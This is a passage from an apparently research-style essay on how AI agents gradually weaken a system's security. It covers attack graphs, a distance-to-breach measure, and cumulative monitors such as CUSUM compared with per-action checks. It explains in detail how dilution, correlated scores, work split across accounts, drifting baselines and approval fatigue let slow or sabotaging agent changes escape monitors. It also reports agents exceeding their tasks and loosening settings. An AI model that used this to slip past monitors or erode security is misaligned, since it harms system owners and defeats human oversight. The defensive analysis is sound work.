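In nearly all of these studies, agents weakened security while trying to do something else, such as install a program, repair a service or fulfill a user's request. The weaker setting was a shortcut or a side effect.

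Almost all the tests were also short and started from a clean system. Kozak and colleagues allowed at most 100 rounds per task. Gao and colleagues typically allowed 30 minutes and rebuilt the system before each attempt, and Ji and colleagues reset theirs before every run. In *Boiling the Frog*, changes carried over from one request to the next, but for at most twenty turns. Shaw's models wrote each file with no memory of the previous one. Kraishan, and separately Sakib and colleagues, examined pull requests from real projects, but these contain proposed code, which may differ from the settings on a running system.

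None of these researchers followed an agent on one live system for months and counted the weak settings still in place at the end. An error rate alone can't provide that number. On average, and once things have settled down, it is:

weak settings in place = changes per month × error rate × months until someone corrects each one

Suppose the bicycle company's agent keeps making sixty changes a month and a weak setting lasts six months. At the rate of 1.8% per step that Kozak and colleagues found, the company would have about 6 weak settings at any time. At their rate of 21% per task, it would have about 76.

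The right rate for the company's changes is probably somewhere between the per-step rate of 1.8% and the per-task rate. Many steps only read a file or check a status, so the rate per actual change is probably higher than 1.8%. Each of the company's changes solved one problem, so it resembles a task more than a step, but most were much simpler than setting up software from scratch. Restarting a server, for example, offers few opportunities to expose a password. The rate may well be lower for current models than for those of 2025.

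The time until correction is even harder to estimate, because none of the studies measured it on live systems. It probably varies far more than the error rate. A setting that breaks something will be fixed within hours, but one that only grants too much access can last for years, as Microsoft's storage token did. Agents also repair weak settings, including ones that people created, and a fair count would subtract those repairs. An agent that makes one bad change a month and corrects two old ones is improving the company's security if all three are about equally serious.

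The error rate may also change as a system ages. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) examines how this can happen in software. Agents read a project's existing files before they write new ones, so they can copy old vulnerabilities into new code. To isolate the effect, the researchers gave agents the same task in several versions of a project, where the related code was secure, insecure or absent. Insecure settings could plausibly spread in the same way. If the bicycle company adds a second database in the autumn, its agent may look up the firewall rule for the first one and open the new database to the same 65,536 addresses.

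## How small changes combine into a path for an attacker

The number of weak settings is a poor guide to how easy a system is to attack. A company with seventy weak settings on machines that hold nothing valuable may be safer than one with four that together let an attacker get from the internet to its customer records. Security engineers study such combinations with attack graphs, which map the steps an attacker could take from a foothold to a target.

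### From facts to paths

*MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) describes a program that builds attack graphs by logical deduction. The program became the standard research tool, and *A Survey of MulVAL Extensions and Their Attack Scenarios Coverage* (Tayouri, Baum and colleagues, 2022) found 938 academic publications that mention it.

The program starts from a list of facts about a network: which machines have known flaws, which services they run, which machines can connect to which, who has accounts, and where the data is. It also has a set of general rules about what attackers can gain from such facts. Each rule has this form:

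conclusion :- condition 1, condition 2, …

In MulVAL, a rule's conclusion holds if all its conditions hold. Under one rule, an attacker can run programs on a machine if a service there has a flaw that outsiders can exploit and the attacker can reach that service over the network. Under another, anyone who controls a machine can reach whatever that machine can reach.

MulVAL applies the rules repeatedly, adding each conclusion to the list of facts, until nothing new follows. The final list includes everything an attacker could read or change. MulVAL then compares this with the owner's policy on who may access what, reports every violation, and can trace the steps that led to it. In the resulting attack graph, a step is possible only if all the conditions leading into it are met, as Stan, Bitton and colleagues (2019) explain in *Heuristic Approach Towards Countermeasure Selection using Attack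 Graphs*. An attacker needs only one of the steps leading to a privilege to gain it, because there are often several ways to gain the same thing.

In one of Ou and colleagues' examples, an attacker wants a project plan stored on employees' workstations. The attacker uses one flaw to take over the public web server, then another to take over a file server that the web server can reach. The workstations load their programs from that file server, so the attacker alters one and waits for an employee to run it. Neither flaw was on a workstation, so someone who checked only the workstations would have found nothing wrong.

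The same reasoning can show that a flaw is harmless in a particular network. Ou and colleagues also ran MulVAL on part of a real network with seven hundred users. The workstations had four known flaws, but only one let an outsider in. The other three were useful only to someone who already had access to the machine, and the administrators trusted everyone with that access. They patched only the first flaw and avoided the restarts needed to fix the others.

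### Why the computation is feasible

Some earlier tools tried to map every state a network could pass through during an attack. A network described by n yes-or-no facts has 2ⁿ possible states, so mapping them all quickly becomes impractical as n grows. *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis* (Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik, 2002) cites a test with only five machines and eight kinds of attack. Describing the network's state took 229 yes-or-no facts, which allow about 10⁶⁹ combinations. The tool ran for two hours and produced a graph with 5,948 nodes and 68,364 edges.

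Ammann and colleagues avoided this by assuming monotonicity, which means an attacker never loses a privilege once gained and no attack step prevents another. Facts can then change only from false to true during an attack. The order of the steps no longer matters, so the program can keep one growing list of facts instead of a separate record for each sequence. Every round of deduction either adds a fact or ends the computation, so 229 facts need at most 229 rounds. In general, with A facts and E possible attack steps, the running time grows no faster than A²E.

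MulVAL relies on the same assumption. On a desktop computer in 2005, it analyzed a network of 1,000 machines in under four seconds and one of 2,000 in about 16 seconds. At that speed, a company with 2,000 machines that makes sixty changes a month could repeat the analysis after each change, using about 16 minutes of computing time a month.

Real attacks sometimes break the assumption. For example, an attack may crash the service it exploits, which closes that route. Ammann and colleagues argue that this rarely matters, because an attacker who controls the machine can usually restart the service.

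Ordinary attack graphs also leave out the possibility that someone catches the attacker, and this omission is more serious here. Getting caught is the main way attackers lose privileges. The graphs therefore treat a network with good logs and a network with none as equally safe. The bicycle company's day 27 change would not affect the graph unless the company made traceability part of the target.

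### The bicycle company's path

Suppose, then, that the company most wants to prevent an untraceable theft, in which someone copies the customer records and the evidence has expired by the next quarterly review. Suppose also that the nightly report program runs on the stock database's server. On day 11, the maker of the database software publishes a patch for a flaw that lets anyone who can reach the database run programs on its server. Four rules then describe the danger:

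```
canReach(attacker, database)   :- firewallAdmits(attacker, database).
controls(attacker, database)   :- canReach(attacker, database),
                                  unpatchedFlaw(database).
canCopy(attacker, records)     :- controls(attacker, database),
                                  runsOn(reportProgram, database),
                                  canRead(reportProgram, records).
untraceableTheft(records)      :- canCopy(attacker, records),
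                                  logsExpireBeforeReview.
```

The report program was on that server all along, and the agent's four changes supply the other conditions. On day 4, the agent widens the firewall range to 65,536 addresses. The model is a worst case, in which one of those addresses belongs to an attacker or to a computer that an attacker has taken over. On day 11, the agent pauses the patch job that would have corrected the flaw. On day 19, it gives the report program access to the customer records. On day 27, it cuts log retention to 30 days, which is less than the time between reviews.

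All four conditions must hold, so there is no path to the target until day 27. A company that counted paths after every change would find none after the first three changes and one after the fourth. It would get no warning from the count, and the cut in log retention would look like the whole problem.

A more useful measure is how many further changes would open a path. Let S be the current set of facts and W the weakening changes the agent could still make. The distance to the target, d(S), is the smallest number of changes from W that must be added to S for the program to deduce the target. If d(S) is zero, a path already exists.

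| Moment | Paths to the target | Further changes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Start of June | 0 | 4 |
| After day 4, wider firewall range | 0 | 3 |
| After day 11, patch job paused | 0 | 2 |
| After day 19, broader permission | 0 | 1 |
| After day 27, shorter log retention | 1 | 0 |

The distance falls with each change, so the company has more than three weeks' warning. If it had chosen the simpler target of any theft of customer records, the distance would have fallen from three to zero by day 19. The warning therefore depends on choosing the right target in advance.

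MulVAL has an early version of this measure. It can test whether a network would stay secure if one or two unknown flaws turned up, trying every combination. Tayouri and colleagues mention a later metric that counts how many unknown flaws an attacker would need. To measure distance, a company would test possible setting changes instead of unknown flaws.

### Making the distance useful

The time needed to test every combination of changes rises quickly as the combinations get larger. Suppose the agent could weaken 200 settings and each test takes 0.08 seconds, the time MulVAL needed for a network of three machines. Testing all single changes and pairs would take 27 minutes. Testing all sets of three would take 29 hours, and all sets of four 60 days. Modern computers are much faster, but the number of combinations still grows steeply with each added change.

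Shortcuts can overestimate the distance. Ammann and colleagues distinguish a minimal attack, which has no superfluous steps, from a minimum attack, which has the fewest steps possible. Finding a minimal attack is quick, but finding a minimum one is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Measuring distance raises the same difficulty. A quick search might find a set of five changes, none of them superfluous, and miss a different set of two. The company would then think itself safer than it is. But it mostly needs to know whether the distance is one or two, and an exhaustive search can determine that.

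A harder problem is that the distance may be one from the start. The bicycle company's agent has an administrator's role, so it could make the folder of customer records public in one step. If W includes that change, the distance to a theft of the records stays at one until a path opens, so the measure gives no warning.

One solution is to leave out changes that some other check would almost certainly stop. The distance then counts how many unremarkable changes separate the company from a disaster, which is the relevant number for gradual weakening. The company could also weight each change by how likely a reviewer is to reject it, then look for the combination with the lowest total weight. The accuracy of either measure depends on how well the company judges what reviewers would catch.

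The distance can also fall without any change to a setting. If a software maker announces a flaw in a program the company uses, an attacker may need one fewer change than the day before. The company should therefore recompute the distance when such flaws are announced, as well as when its agent acts. It could then require, perhaps through an automatic rule, that a person approve any change that would bring the distance down to one.

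### Sharing the blame among four changes

Once the path is open, the company may want to know which change caused it. Blaming the last change mostly reflects timing. The agent could have made the same four changes in any order, and the log setting would have looked harmless if it had come first.

Another approach is to ask whether the path would close if the company reversed a particular change. Reversing any one of the four changes would close it, so each was necessary. The test fails when two changes have the same effect. Suppose that on day 22 the agent had added a second firewall rule, for a new supplier, that also opened the database to strangers. Reversing either firewall rule alone would then leave the path open, so the test would count neither as necessary.

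One way around this is a method Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the gains of cooperation in game theory. The company considers every order in which the changes could have happened and counts how often each change opens the path. The original four changes have 24 possible orders. Each change comes last, and so opens the path, in six of them, so each gets 25% of the blame. Adding the second firewall rule raises the number of orders to 120. The two firewall rules then get 5% each, and the patch job, the permission and the log setting get 30% each.

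The two firewall rules together get 10% of the blame, while the single rule got 25%. This is also odd, because opening the database twice is no better than opening it once. The company would do better to group changes with the same effect before dividing the blame.

When choosing which changes to reverse, the cost of each reversal matters more than blame. *Efficient Minimum-Cost Network Hardening via Exploit Dependency Graphs* describes how to compute the lowest-cost set of conditions to change so that an attacker cannot reach a given target. For the bicycle company, the lowest-cost repair is probably to resume the patch job, which costs almost nothing now that the sale is over. That closes the path but leaves the distance at one, so the next pause in patching would reopen it. To return to its position at the start of June, the company has to reverse all four changes.

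### Permissions that come and go

An attack graph describes a system at one moment, but some permissions change back and forth. A program might have broad access during a weekly update and narrow access the rest of the time. If the company records its settings between updates, the graph will not include the broad access.

Parisel (2026), in *Privilege Risk Evolution for Non-Human Identities*, examined this problem in one large organization's account on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The data covered about 31,000 identities used by programs, in about 100 snapshots over roughly a year. Parisel grouped identities that had the same set of permissions, then tracked how identities moved from one set to another.

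Some identities moved between roles in cycles. Parisel calls a cycle an oscillator if every step in it also occurs in reverse, and a ratchet if at least one step does not. For example, a cycle is a ratchet if an identity goes straight from Reader, which can only view things, to Owner, which can change anything and grant access to others, but has to return through Contributor, an intermediate role. An auditor who checks this identity on a day when it is a Reader would rate it as low-risk, even though it regularly becomes an Owner. Parisel recommends rating it by the most powerful role in the cycle.

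In the largest group, with about 1,200 identities, 132 were in ratchets that appeared repeatedly as Parisel varied the length of history analyzed. The clearest ones appeared at 18 of the 21 lengths. Parisel then tested whether one fairly short stretch of history was enough to identify the lasting ratchets. Across three settings, the test flagged 288 cases, 282 of them correctly. All six false alarms came from the setting with the shortest history. The test missed between 19% and 29% of the lasting ratchets.

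These results are weaker evidence than they seem. All the stretches of history end at the same snapshot, so the longer ones contain the shorter ones. A ratchet in the last 15 snapshots will often reappear in the last 20 simply because the data overlap. Parisel acknowledges that the accuracy figures are upper limits because the study made and checked its predictions on the same period. The study covers one organization, and Parisel did not test whether any ratchet had led to a security incident.

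A ratchet doesn't have to involve a rise in privilege either. In a smaller group of about 20 identities, five shared the same ratchet. Parisel gives each cycle a numerical code that records whether the risk score rises, falls or stays the same at each step, and the code for this cycle shows no change throughout. The five identities were moving among equally powerful sets of permissions, perhaps because of some routine automation.

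The study is also little help with permanent gains in access, the pattern that matters most for gradual weakening. Under Parisel's definitions, a ratchet must eventually return to where it started. The bicycle company's report program gained access on day 19 and never lost it, so it was not in a cycle and does not count as a ratchet. Parisel conjectures that only ratchets need investigation. A company that followed this advice would overlook the report program.

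Snapshots can still miss an attacker's path, and monotonicity makes this more worrying. Suppose an attacker uses the unpatched flaw to take over the database server on day 12, and the company narrows the firewall range again on day 15. The attacker may keep control if the server can still connect to the internet. If so, the attacker can copy the customer records once the report program gains its extra permission on day 19. The firewall, the flaw and the permission were never all in the wrong state on the same day, so a fresh graph on any day in June would have shown no path to the records.

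A company can reduce this risk by giving the program every permission and firewall rule that was in force at any time in the past month or so. This will produce some false alarms, because an attacker can't always combine conditions that held at different times. For example, if the firewall range had been wide only before the flaw became public, nobody could have used the two together.

### What no program can decide

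A company might want the stronger guarantee that no future sequence of permitted changes will give an outsider access to its customer records. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, proved that this kind of question is undecidable in general, which means no program can answer it correctly in every case.

One model represents a system as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing it might access, and a list of rights in each cell. Commands change the table by granting or removing rights or by creating new users and files, and a command might first check whether certain rights are present. The question is whether any sequence of commands could put a particular right in a cell that should not have it.

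*The Harrison-Rizzo-Ullman result* (Rothstein, 2005), a set of lecture slides, outlines the proof, which uses such a table to imitate a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. The rights in the table stand for the symbols in the machine's memory, and the commands carry out its steps. The commands are designed to leak a certain right exactly when the machine stops. A program that could always predict leaks could therefore always predict whether a computation will stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that.

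The proof relies on a table that can grow without limit, because a Turing machine has unlimited memory. With a fixed number of users and files, the number of possible tables is finite, and a program could in principle check them all. MulVAL works with a fixed list of machines and accounts, so it always finishes.

Harrison and colleagues also showed that the question is decidable if each command may make only one elementary change. A command could then create an account or grant a right, but not both. New accounts start with no rights and are all alike, so an attacker gains nothing by creating a thousand instead of a few. Tripunitara and Li later corrected the proof for this restricted case in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, because part of the original argument had wrongly assumed that such systems are monotonic.

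The bicycle company's agent can give anyone access to anything, so its changes could clearly open a path for an attacker. The theorem matters more for companies that limit their agents and hope to prove the limits sufficient. They are more likely to get a definite answer if the agent can't create identities or grant permissions, and Amazon's ready-made policy for its own agent mostly prevents both. They can also ask a narrower question, such as whether any three further changes would open a path. A program can always answer that question if the list of possible changes is finite.

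### Missing facts and missing rules

In practice, companies run into trouble long before the theoretical limit, because an attack graph is only as complete as its list of facts. If nobody has recorded that the report program runs on the database server, the graph won't show the bicycle company's path, even though an attacker could still use it. A wrong fact can add a false path, which someone will probably investigate and dismiss, but a missing fact usually hides a real path without alerting anyone.

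People have to supply some of the facts. MulVAL's users had to enter by hand where data was stored and who had an account on each machine. An agent that makes sixty changes a month can quickly make these records outdated.

Facts from automatic scans also become outdated. MulVAL's scanner took about four minutes to check one machine. When Ou and colleagues ran it on 33 machines around the world, 25 responded within ten minutes and 29 within fifteen, when the test ended. An analysis run then would have relied on old data, or none, for the other four. Scanning more often reduces the problem, and cloud providers can now supply many settings directly.

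The rules also have gaps. Ou and colleagues wrote theirs for Linux machines, and cloud services need different ones. In Amazon's cloud, for instance, a user who can start servers and assign roles to them can start a server with more access than the user has. Each permission looks ordinary, and a program without a rule for the combination won't detect the risk.

In *Scalable Privilege Analysis for Multi-Cloud Big Data Platforms*, Sitharaman, Karim and colleagues (2025) looked for such chains in a simulated Amazon environment with 250 users and 45 roles. In their main example, a developer who should have access only to test data can take on a second role that can read the production database. They found 12 users with a route like this to production systems. They report that their method is ten times faster than a common alternative, but they only sketch the supporting proofs, and two of the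 four researchers work for a security company.

Tayouri and colleagues measured the gaps more systematically by comparing all the rules that researchers had published for MulVAL by the end of 2021 with ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques. The rules covered 42 of 205 techniques, though these tended to be the popular ones and accounted for 34% of the catalogue's links between techniques and known groups of attackers. The rules covered only 3 of the 37 techniques that help attackers avoid detection. Tayouri and colleagues concluded that MulVAL was not yet a reliable tool for assessing risk.

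Wachter (2023), in *Graph Models for Cybersecurity*, notes that a 2005 survey had already listed many of these problems, such as scaling up, obtaining the data, and working out which machines can reach which, and that researchers had still only partly solved them. A company should therefore treat a path in the graph as a reason to act, but shouldn't take the absence of one as proof of safety. The distance can also be wrong if the list of facts omits an open port or an old account, so a company that calculates a distance of two may really be one change away from a breach.

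## Why checking each change on its own misses the accumulation

A per-action monitor needs only the current change, which is far less information than an attack graph needs, but it doesn't reuse its past judgements. Keeping those judgements and adding them up takes very little extra work. Factories have long used this method to detect machines that are slowly going out of adjustment, and the statistics behind it show how much a company can lose by judging each change alone.

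### A score for each change

Suppose a monitor gives every change a suspicion score, which is higher the more the change appears to weaken security. The company chooses a threshold, and any score above it sets off an alarm. If the company raises the threshold, fewer harmless changes set off alarms (false alarms), but more harmful changes go undetected (missed detections).

In this example, the monitor's scores for harmless changes follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Scores for harmful changes have a mean of 0.5 and the same standard deviation. A randomly chosen harmful change therefore scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one only 64% of the time. Some real detectors do better on obvious mistakes, and one tested by Kozak and colleagues had 61% recall with no false alarms. But a weak monitor is a fairer model for changes that each look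 reasonable.

An agent now makes twenty changes, either all harmless or all harmful. The company first tries a threshold of 3 for each change:

```
Harmless:  P(one score > 3)        = 0.00135
           P(at least one in 20)   = 1 − (1 − 0.00135)^20 = 2.7%

Harmful:   P(one score > 3)        = 0.00621
           P(at least one in 20)   = 1 − (1 − 0.00621)^20 = 12%
```

The monitor misses the harmful agent 88% of the time. If the company instead adds up the twenty scores, it can choose a threshold for the total that gives the same false-alarm rate:

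```
Harmless total:  mean 0, standard deviation √20 = 4.47
Threshold:       1.93 × 4.47 = 8.64, which gives 2.7% false alarms
Harmful total:   mean 20 × 0.5 = 10, standard deviation 4.47
                 P(total > 8.64) = 62%
```

Adding the changes together helps because the harmful part of the total grows in proportion to the number of changes, while the random part grows only with the square root of that number. With sixty harmful changes, checking the total would catch the agent 97% of the time. Lowering the threshold for single changes is a poor substitute, because catching the harmful agent 62% of the time would require a threshold of about 2.17, which would give a false alarm for 26% of harmless agents.

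The example makes detection easier by assuming that every change by the harmful agent is harmful. The bicycle company's agent made four weakening changes among sixty. With the same scores, the June total would exceed its threshold less than 5% of the time, hardly more often than for a harmless agent. At four harmful changes in every sixty, the company would need about 3,400 changes, or more than four and a half years, for an even chance of an alarm. Halving the share of harmful changes would quadruple that time. The company would do better to add up the scores of only the changes that affect firewalls, permissions, patches and logs, so that fifty-odd server restarts and disk expansions don't obscure the four weakening changes.

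### Tests that run continuously

The company would rather not wait for twenty changes before checking the total. But if it checks the total after every change, with a threshold of 1.93 standard deviations each time, it has twenty chances of a false alarm instead of one.

*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) describes a test that allows repeated checking. After each change, the monitor calculates how many times more likely the score is for a harmful change than for a harmless one, takes the logarithm, and adds it to a running total. For the scores in this example, the monitor adds 0.5 × score − 0.125. A score of 0.25 is equally likely either way and adds nothing.

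The test has an upper limit, at which it declares the agent harmful, and a lower limit, at which it declares the agent harmless. Between them it waits for more evidence. If α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm and β the acceptable chance of a missed detection, the limits are approximately:

```
upper = ln((1 − β)/α) = ln(0.62/0.027) =  3.13
lower = ln(β/(1 − α)) = ln(0.38/0.973) = −0.94
```

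These limits give roughly the same error rates as the twenty-change total. On average, though, the test needs only about 13 changes to reach a decision on a harmful agent and 7 on a harmless one. (The true averages are slightly higher, because the total usually overshoots a limit.)

Wald's test ends once it has cleared the agent. That suits inspecting a crate of goods better than monitoring an agent, which keeps working and may behave differently after an update. Continuing the running total would not help, because a hundred harmless changes would move it so far in the agent's favor that the agent could make about a hundred harmful ones before the total returned to zero.

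The British statistician E. S. Page solved this in 1954 with the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. If xₙ is the score of the latest change, the total is:

```
Cₙ = max(0, Cₙ₋₁ + xₙ − a),   starting from C₀ = 0
alarm when Cₙ > h
```

The allowance a is subtracted from every score, so the total tends to fall while the agent behaves normally. The total can't fall below zero, so earlier good behaviour can't build up to offset later weakening. University of the Aegean's *Statistical Process Control* (2026), a set of lecture slides, recommends an allowance of half the shift that the company most wants to detect, which is 0.25 here. A smaller allowance is better for detecting slower weakening, but the company then needs a higher threshold h to avoid false alarms.

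A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer and detection slower. The following averages, calculated with a standard approximation, assume an allowance of 0.25 and an agent whose changes suddenly all become harmful:

| Threshold h | Changes between false alarms | Changes until detection |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 140 (about ten weeks) | 17 |
| 8 | 740 (about a year) | 29 |
| 12 | 5,700 (about eight years) | 45 |

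At sixty changes a month, a cumulative monitor with a threshold of 8 catches the agent in about two weeks and gives one false alarm a year. A per-action monitor with a threshold of 3 gives false alarms equally often but takes 161 changes, or almost three months, to catch the agent. Per-action monitoring is the older method, and *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) traces it to Walter Shewhart's work on factory quality in the 1920s and 1930s. Shewhart's rule raised an alarm when a single measurement fell outside set limits. Halme and Koivunen note that ignoring earlier data can make the rule very slow to detect small changes.

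Halme and Koivunen explain that no other rule with the same average time between false alarms has a shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM, provided that the scores are independent and the company knows both distributions. The delay grows with the logarithm of the time between false alarms, so making false alarms half as frequent delays detection by only five or six more changes here.

CUSUM shouldn't replace the check on single changes. A change with a score of 4 would exceed a per-change threshold of 3, but it would bring the CUSUM total less than halfway to its threshold of 8. A company needs the per-change check to catch an agent that opens the whole customer database in one step, and CUSUM to catch one that opens it gradually.

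Dilution also affects CUSUM. With four harmful changes in sixty, the average score rises by only 0.03, far less than the allowance of 0.25, so the total keeps falling back to zero. At a threshold of 8, the alarm would sound about every 510 changes, compared with 740 for a harmless agent, so an alarm is almost useless as evidence. *Many Steps into One* (2026) points out that most analyses of badly tuned CUSUM tests assume that the total still tends to rise after the shift the test is meant to detect. A company can't assume this about an agent that mostly does good work.

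### Why most alarms are false

Even a good detector gives mostly false alarms when real attacks are rare. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) gives the example of a small office whose computers produce a million log records a day. At ten records per event, that makes 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions.

Suppose the detector catches every intrusion and gives a false alarm for only one harmless event in 100,000. It then raises two real alarms and one false one each day, so about 66% of alarms are real. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, with the same false-alarm rate, 58% of alarms are real. If it catches them all but gives a false alarm for one harmless event in 1,000, there are 100 false alarms a day and only 2% of alarms are real. The share of alarms that are real therefore depends much more on the false-alarm rate than on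 the detection rate.

The twenty-change total has the same problem. Suppose a company computes it once for each of 1,000 agents, one of which is sabotaging its systems. About 27 of the honest agents would set off the alarm, and the saboteur would have a 62% chance of doing so. Only about 2% of alarms would come from the saboteur, so the company can't reasonably shut down every agent that triggers one.

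But it could look at the settings the agent changed, which takes less work and is more likely to find a problem. Honest agents also weaken security, probably much more often than agents commit sabotage. If four changes in sixty are harmful, as at the bicycle company, about a quarter of the alarms from the per-change threshold of 3 are correct, so the detector can be fairly useful for finding bad settings even when it is nearly worthless for finding bad agents.

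Axelsson expected that a security officer would soon learn to ignore a detector if half its alarms were false. He relied on studies of operators in places like power stations and paper mills, because nobody had run such experiments on intrusion detection. But ignoring every alarm makes the detector pointless, and acting on every one is expensive. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as a middle course. A company could handle an agent's changes in a similar way, by doing nothing when the CUSUM total is low, checking the affected settings automatically when it is moderate, and having a person look at them when it is high.

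### When adding up fails

The calculations so far assume that honest scores average zero, that scores are independent, and that one agent makes all the changes. All three assumptions may fail in real systems, and the table shows what happens to the twenty-change total when one of them does.

| Departure from the example | False alarms if the company keeps its threshold of 8.64 | Detection after it resets thresholds to give 2.7% false alarms overall |
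|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 62% |
| Honest changes average 0.2 instead of 0 | 15% | 28% |
| Every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.1 | 13% | 27% |
| Five accounts make four changes each, and the company totals each account separately | Almost none | 27% |

Honest changes probably tend to loosen settings, since people notice overly strict rules sooner and, as Ji and colleagues found, agents often do more than a task requires. A company can measure this tendency and subtract it, but that leaves a smaller gap between honest and harmful agents. The company should also keep track of what it subtracts, because looser settings weaken the system whatever the agent's intent. An alarm raised when there is no sabotage may still reflect a real loss of security.

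Correlated errors are harder to fix. If a language model scores every change and consistently overlooks problems with storage permissions, adding up its scores also adds up that error. An agent's errors can also be related, as in Kozak and colleagues' study, where insecure steps came in clusters. Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that a deployed model's outputs depend on one another because earlier answers, tool results and user feedback influence later outputs.

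More data doesn't solve this problem. If the scores were independent, the company could detect even a small shift by waiting long enough, but with a correlation of 0.1 between every pair, the chance of detecting it at a 2.7% false-alarm rate never exceeds about 36%, however many changes the company adds up. Scores from a different model, or from a program that counts the addresses a firewall rule admits, might help more than another thousand scores from the same model.

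Companies often spread work over several accounts for innocent reasons. One agent may handle the network, another databases and a third costs, each with its own identity. Combining their scores would restore the 62% detection rate in the example, but including many harmless agents would also add noise. Halme and Koivunen describe a compromise that runs a separate CUSUM for each stream of data and adds the results. Since none of the totals can fall below zero, a well-behaved agent's total can't cancel out a harmful one's. The method also works when the streams don't all change at the same time.

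The best method depends on how many streams have changed. Halme and Koivunen simulated 100 streams and kept the total strength of the change constant. Methods that look for a few strong signals detected the change fastest when only one stream changed, and a method that combines many faint signals did better when most streams changed. A company may not know which case it faces. It could also add up the scores of all changes that affect the same thing. All four of the bicycle company's changes would then count towards the total for its customer records, even if four different agents had made them.

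A simple total also doesn't show whether the changes combine into a path for an attacker. If the company has an attack graph, it can add points to any change that reduces the number of further changes an attacker would need.

The last way a monitor can fail is by continually updating its baseline for normal behaviour. Suppose the monitor subtracts a moving average of past scores from each new score, and gives each new score a weight of 5% in that average. If the agent's scores then rise permanently by 0.5, the monitor at first counts the full 0.5 as suspicious, but after sixty changes it counts only about 0.02. The system keeps getting weaker for as long as the agent continues, but the excess adds up to no more than 10 on average, the same as twenty harmful changes counted in full.

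Axelsson warned in 2000 that an attacker could train a self-learning detector to accept bad behaviour. Slow deterioration has the same effect, even without malicious intent. The obvious remedy is to compare behaviour with a fixed baseline, although Xie notes that fixed baselines may be inadequate when agents learn or their inputs change.

### How detectors have performed on AI agents

In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) tested CUSUM alarms on 2,823 recorded agent runs. Many of the runs contained failures that Dubey had introduced, such as loops, tool errors or a gradual departure from the goal. Dubey compared the CUSUM monitor with one that judged each step alone. The CUSUM monitor detected 9 percentage points more failures when the run ended within three steps of the failure, 14 points more when it ended four to eight steps after, and 40 points more when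 it ended nine or more steps after. The growing advantage is what the arithmetic predicts, although the two monitors also differed in other ways.

The thresholds did not carry over from one model to another. When Dubey calibrated the monitor on one model and used it on another doing the same tasks, it did no better than chance and raised alarms on 75% of healthy runs. It worked again after recalibration on the new model. An operations agent may get a new model several times a year, and the company would have to redefine normal behavior each time. If the new model is less careful, recalibration could hide the difference. The monitor also did poorly on failures that arose naturally, and most of the failures had little to do with security.

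Over a short period, a monitor has little evidence to add up. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes a replay of 48 recorded streams of agent work under attack, each four tasks long. One sequential monitor stopped 31 of the streams and another stopped 25, typically after two or three tasks. Neither gave a false alarm on 48 streams without an attack, but with so few streams, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 6%. The paper concludes that over such short periods, a company also needs to limit what the agent can access.

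The test closest to gradual weakening is CSTM-Bench, a benchmark from April 2026 in which the evidence of an attack is spread over many separate sessions with an agent. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) used it to compare three detectors, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6. One judged each session separately, another read the complete log of all sessions at once, and the third read only a memory of the 50 messages that a separate program selected as most notable.

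The 26 attack scenarios came in two versions. In the original version, every attack included at least one session that looked suspicious by itself. The reworded version hid more of the evidence, and in 12 of its scenarios the judge that reviewed sessions individually found nothing suspicious in any of them. Another 28 scenarios were harmless, half of them built to resemble attacks.

| Detector | Attacks caught, original (of 26) | Attacks caught, reworded (of 26) | Caught among the 12 with no suspicious session | False alarms (of 28) |
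|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge of single sessions | 26 | 14 | 0 | 12 |
| Reader of the full log | 23 | 13 | 5 | 7 |
| Small selective memory | 25 | 19 | 6 | 3 |

The judge of single sessions and the reader of the full log both lost almost half their detections. The judge's loss was partly to be expected, because Azarafrooz chose wording that the same judge accepted. The full-log reader's loss is more surprising, because it had all the evidence and even the longest log filled only 15% of the text the model could read at once. It still missed six attacks that the judge of single sessions caught. Giving a model the whole record evidently doesn't guarantee that it will add up the evidence.

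The selective memory held up best, mostly because it kept harmless messages from burying a suspicious one. Among the 14 attacks with a suspicious session, it caught 13, while the full log caught 8. It was not much better at combining messages that all looked innocent, although its overall score suggests otherwise. Among the 12 attacks with no suspicious session, it caught 6 and the full log caught 5.

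These differences could easily be due to chance, as Azarafrooz warns that the confidence intervals are wide and overlap. Azarafrooz also used only one family of models, with unrefined prompts. Azarafrooz works for the company Intrinsec AI, and the paper mentions a commercial version of such a memory. The scenarios are synthetic and concern what users ask agents to do, so they are only indirect evidence about changes to a live system's settings.

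### Approval fatigue

Many companies have a person check each action, but people who see too many requests get tired and stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approved 93% of permission prompts, a figure that Ji and colleagues cite as a sign of the pressure to reduce human review. By August 2026 the share was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

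Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced the command in one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous one. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful.

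Suppose an engineer has to approve or reject each of the bicycle company's sixty June changes, and has a 13.6% chance of rejecting each of the four that weaken security. The chance of stopping at least one of the four is 44%. If the chance of rejecting each one is 5%, the chance of stopping at least one falls to 19%. Both results are probably too high, because the commands in the experiment were obviously dangerous and the agent's four changes were not.

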